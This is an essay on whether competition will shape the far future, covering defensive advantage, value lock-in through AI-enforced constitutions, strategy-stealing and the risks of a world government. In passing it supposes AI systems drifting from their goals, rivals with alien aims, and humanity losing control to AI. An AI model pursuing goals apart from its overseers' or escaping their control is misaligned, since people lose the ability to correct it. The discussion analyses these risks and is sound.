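If defending takes far fewer resources than attacking, a community can ignore its competitors without losing its land to them, and it needs no world government or agreement with anyone to do so. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers across the continents, but for thousands of years they couldn't reach the most remote islands. Assadi suggests that this is why the people of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life.

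Their protection ended when ships improved. The British founded a penal colony in the Andamans in 1858, and disease killed most of the Great Andamanese within a few decades. On North Sentinel Island, people still live by hunting, fishing and gathering. They shoot arrows at strangers, but today their safety depends mainly on Indian law, which forbids anyone to approach. That law is a kind of coordinated choice, made by a powerful state without the islanders' involvement.

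Some futurists expect space to favour defenders, since attackers would have to cross enormous distances. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that nothing can travel between them. A community could therefore compete as hard as its rivals until it was safe, and only then live as it wished. But it might have to wait a very long time, and it would have to still want the same things after all that competition. A defensive advantage also protects a community only from outsiders, so it would still need a way to limit any competition among its own companies or AI systems.

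People can sometimes create a defensive advantage deliberately. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of fire. Societies make buildings harder to burn, install alarms and pay for fire brigades, rather than trying to make matches safe. As of 2014, the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen thinks people could protect buildings against engineered diseases in a similar way. But he also fears that advanced AI will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. If any small group could use one, no community would be safe within its own borders, and the case for some worldwide authority would be much stronger.

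### Putting a number on the unchosen future

Assadi combines his conditions into a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future, one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Suppose there is a 70% chance that no lasting world government forms. If none forms, there is a 60% chance that independent parties also fail to coordinate strongly enough. If they fail too, there is a 50% chance that defenders have no strong advantage. The chance that none of the conditions holds is then

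0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21.

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of them, its probability is at least 21%. (This assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI first. With a 20% chance that it does, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.8, or about 17%.)

These values are illustrative, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate. He argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires confidence that at least one condition will hold. If the three conditions were equally likely to fail, each one's chance of failure would have to be about 21% or lower to bring the bound under 1%.

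The bound assumes that people can't choose their future unless one of the conditions holds. There are at least two ways they could, though Assadi says it is difficult to see how. First, weaker versions of the conditions might be enough in combination. For example, inspectors might need a year to discover a secret AI project, while defenders could hold out against a rival with a one-year lead but not a ten-year one. Neither the coordination nor the defence would be strong, but together they might stop the cheat from winning. Second, competition might leave several stable outcomes open, as it did with the side of the road people drive on, and people could choose among them.

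If the absence of all three conditions led to an evolutionary future only 60% of the time, the 21% would fall to about 13%. However, people could have at least one of the conditions and still fail to choose. A world government, for example, might permit competition it could have stopped, or ban a practice without understanding the consequences. If people failed in 30% of the remaining cases, that would add 0.79 × 0.3, or about 24 percentage points, for a total of about 36%. The true probability could therefore be well above or below 21%. The calculation is more useful for locating a disagreement than for estimating the probability, since two people who reach different totals can see which numbers they disagree about.

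### Values that outlast their authors

A world government or a treaty would not settle the long-run future if each generation changed its aims. People die, and their successors often disagree with them. Written instructions preserve only some of what their writers meant. Assadi argues that advanced AI could remove these obstacles. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a discussion on the EA Forum, compares an AI-enforced constitution to having the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton interpret the US Constitution in place of the Supreme Court.

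An AI system could preserve its instructions by keeping several copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of being damaged in any year, and the system compares the copies annually and restores the version that most of them share. It would lose the original only if most of the copies were damaged in the same year.

| Copies | Chance of losing the original in a year | Chance of keeping it for 1,000 years |
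|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 74% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 99% |
| 9 | 0.000001% | 99.999% |

With nine copies, the chance of losing the original in a million years would be about 1%. The calculation assumes that damage to each copy is independent, so it doesn't cover an enemy or a software fault that corrupts them all at once.

Once the instructions are preserved, something still has to carry them out. AI systems could do most of the work, make the important decisions and enforce the law. If one of them began to pursue different goals, the others could reset it to an earlier state. People who disagreed with the instructions would then have no human soldiers or officials to win over.

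The same methods would also preserve mistakes, because comparing copies restores the original text whether or not it was right. Madison enslaved more than a hundred people, and the Constitution he helped to write barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress end the import of slaves. That protection expired, and later generations abolished slavery itself after a civil war. If the founders had been able to appoint incorruptible machines to enforce their original bargain forever, abolition might have been impossible.

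The philosopher William MacAskill hopes to avoid such mistakes through a "long reflection", in which civilisation would spend centuries debating what a good society is before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values. Robin Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that a central power strong enough to protect this reflection could itself fix values permanently. Hanson expects values to converge much faster if a central power regulates competition than if nobody does.

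Hanson also doubts that immortality would keep an AI's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but their values change. Software can last forever too, but even an undamaged program can stop working when everything around it changes. An instruction to protect families might become just as useless in a world of digital minds that copy themselves. These examples make it doubtful that anyone could fix values for millions of years. They are weaker evidence about a few centuries, because an AI could be restored from a backup, which no city or firm has been able to do with its founders.

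### Can good values win a fair contest?

People might not need to stop competition if their values could survive it. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) examines a reason to think those values could. Suppose people with good values control 99% of the world's resources, and an AI with an alien aim controls 1%. The people divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI, and each group copies whatever the AI does to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI on average, so people should keep 99% of the total.

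The strategy-stealing assumption is named after an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, where an extra mark never hurts. If the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method, so no such method can exist. Applied to values, the assumption is that agents with good values can copy any rival's winning strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. A rival that wants to fill the universe with paperclips must first acquire land, energy and weapons. Agents that want happy lives can acquire the same things in the same way and later use them differently.

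Joe Carlsmith thinks people's values could direct work that AI systems do, and he examined this hope in a talk in July 2025. He warned against confusing two problems. In the first, competition leaves every party worse off than it needs to be. Suppose two civilisations set out to settle the same 100 galaxies. Each gets 50 if they travel economically, but if they race, each still reaches 50 and burns 20 of them as fuel. An agreement to travel economically could therefore help them both. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that future technology will make such agreements possible.

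The problem is harder if one civilisation values growth itself. Carlsmith compares such agents to locusts, a label he later regretted. They want to expand and consume as fast as possible, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. They don't regard the burnt galaxies as a loss, so they would gain nothing from an agreement to save them. An opponent that wants to live in those galaxies can copy the strategy only by destroying them.

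Carlsmith slightly overstates the difficulty when he says that people can't coordinate with such agents. A war would slow their growth, so they might accept a border to avoid one. But they would want to move the border as soon as they were strong enough, and growing slightly faster could make them so. Suppose two groups start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends part of its income on the things it values and grows by 2.5%. After 1,000 years, the first has about 130 times as much as the second. The second group could postpone its spending, as Christiano's argument recommends, but this would only make sense if it could eventually spend safely.

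Carlsmith lists several other ways in which good values could be a disadvantage. The remedies in the table are possibilities, not his own proposals.

| Source of the disadvantage | How a rival could benefit | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Moral limits | It lies, steals or exploits its workers | Courts and reputations that make this costly |
| Fragile human bodies | It threatens the air, food or climate that people need | Shelters, sensors and medicine |
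| Concern about successors' values | It makes new AI systems without checking what they want | Quicker and cheaper checks |
| Caution | It expands while others are still thinking | An agreed waiting period |
| Unpersuasive ideas | It holds values that are easier to spread | Limits on manipulation |

None of these disadvantages is certain. An agent that keeps its promises may find more partners, and one that checks its successors may avoid a rebellion. The assumption also needs to hold only against rivals that actually arise, and Carlsmith admits he can make it fail by picking whichever rival he likes. But competition could produce agents that value growth, because those that value it slightly more will tend to leave more successors.

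He thinks the best futures would probably require people to constrain competition. They might have to forbid the creation of agents that value growth for its own sake, or limit military power, reproduction and the settlement of space. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him. Much less control would be necessary if territory in space were much easier to defend than to attack, because a peaceful civilisation could then keep whatever it reached first, and growth-loving rivals would take only the rest.

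### The case against central control

A power that can prevent dangerous competitors from arising can also prevent opponents and reformers. Bostrom, who sees large benefits in a singleton, warns that if it goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. At present a badly governed country can lose people to its neighbours, copy their inventions or learn from their example. East Germany lost about three million people to the West before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who remained could compare their lives with what they saw on West German television. Under a world tyranny, there would be no other country to flee to or compare with their own.

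Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide tyranny could be unusually stable. A national dictator who stops all change risks falling behind other countries, so he has to permit some new technology and guess which kinds are safe. A world dictator could forbid all change because there would be no other countries to fall behind.

Hanson fears that a world government could decay as well as become tyrannical. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he notes that empires have repeatedly risen and fallen, and that strong regulation has made nuclear power much more expensive. He argues elsewhere that competition between the largest units is the only robust remedy for such decay so far. A world government might also stop people from settling space, since distant colonies would be hard to control. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries most about a government that avoids decay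 and competently pursues bad values.

Decay and permanent tyranny are compatible fears, because a world government could become poor and incompetent and still remain in power. Rivals often finished off the empires that decayed, but a world government would have no rivals.

These dangers remain even if the arrangement isn't called a government. Assadi thinks it may be more promising to promote coordination among many countries than a world state, and coordination would at least keep power divided. But an agreement that nobody could leave, and that could stop any competitor, would meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton if it acted as one agency. Its members could decide together to silence a minority. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could protect a variety of societies within it, which would preserve some of the benefits of comparison, but only for as long as the singleton allowed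 that variety.

Besides citing these dangers, Hanson defends competition on its record. It has shaped life for about four billion years, and he thinks the lives of creatures with brains have been worth living on average. He accepts that competition will keep changing his descendants, including what they value. If they came to communicate mostly in text and lost interest in music, for instance, he wouldn't think the future terrible. He would rather improve society through small experiments that others can copy than risk everything on one ruler.

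The historical record is less reassuring than Hanson suggests, because it contains no period in which competitors could copy whole minds or redesign what those minds wanted. Until now, even ruthless rulers have needed workers and soldiers who eat, rest and raise children, which has limited how far competition could eliminate the things people value. Hanson has predicted that continued competition will lead our descendants to value reproduction directly. That is close to the world Carlsmith fears, so the two disagree more about how bad such a world would be than about whether competition leads there.

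### What would settle the argument

Whether people should accept central control depends on how a competitive future would compare with a good and a bad central power. Let a well-chosen future be worth 1, a competitive future *c*, and a future under a bad central power *t*. If a central power has a chance *p* of turning out well, creating it is better on average than leaving competition alone when

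*p* + (1 − *p*)*t* > *c*.

The table shows how large *p* must be in four cases.

| | A bad central power is worth nothing (*t* = 0) | A bad central power is as bad as a good one is good (*t* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Competition preserves half the value (*c* = 0.5) | More than 50% | More than 75% |
| Competition preserves a tenth (*c* = 0.1) | More than 10% | More than 55% |

Even someone who expects competition to destroy nearly everything of value should reject a central power that is more likely than not to become a cruel tyranny. Supporters of control have to show that competition would be very harmful, that the power they want to create would probably remain good after its founders were gone, and that weaker measures would fail, such as better defences or treaties limited to a few dangerous practices.

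Defenders of competition have to show that agents which value growth would not arise, could not conquer everyone else, or would create a world worth having. Carlsmith takes the last possibility seriously. Such agents would have to be intelligent enough to build spacecraft and solve new problems, and consciousness may be a normal result of that kind of intelligence. Their world might also be as varied as an ecosystem. But if consciousness used resources and an efficient mind could work without it, competition might eliminate it, and no one would be left to enjoy that world.

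Some of these questions can be studied now. Researchers can test whether AI systems that help train their successors pass on their goals accurately. Engineers can measure whether defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases are becoming cheaper relative to the attacks. Governments can give an international inspectorate a narrow power over AI for a fixed number of years and see whether it gives the power back when the term ends.
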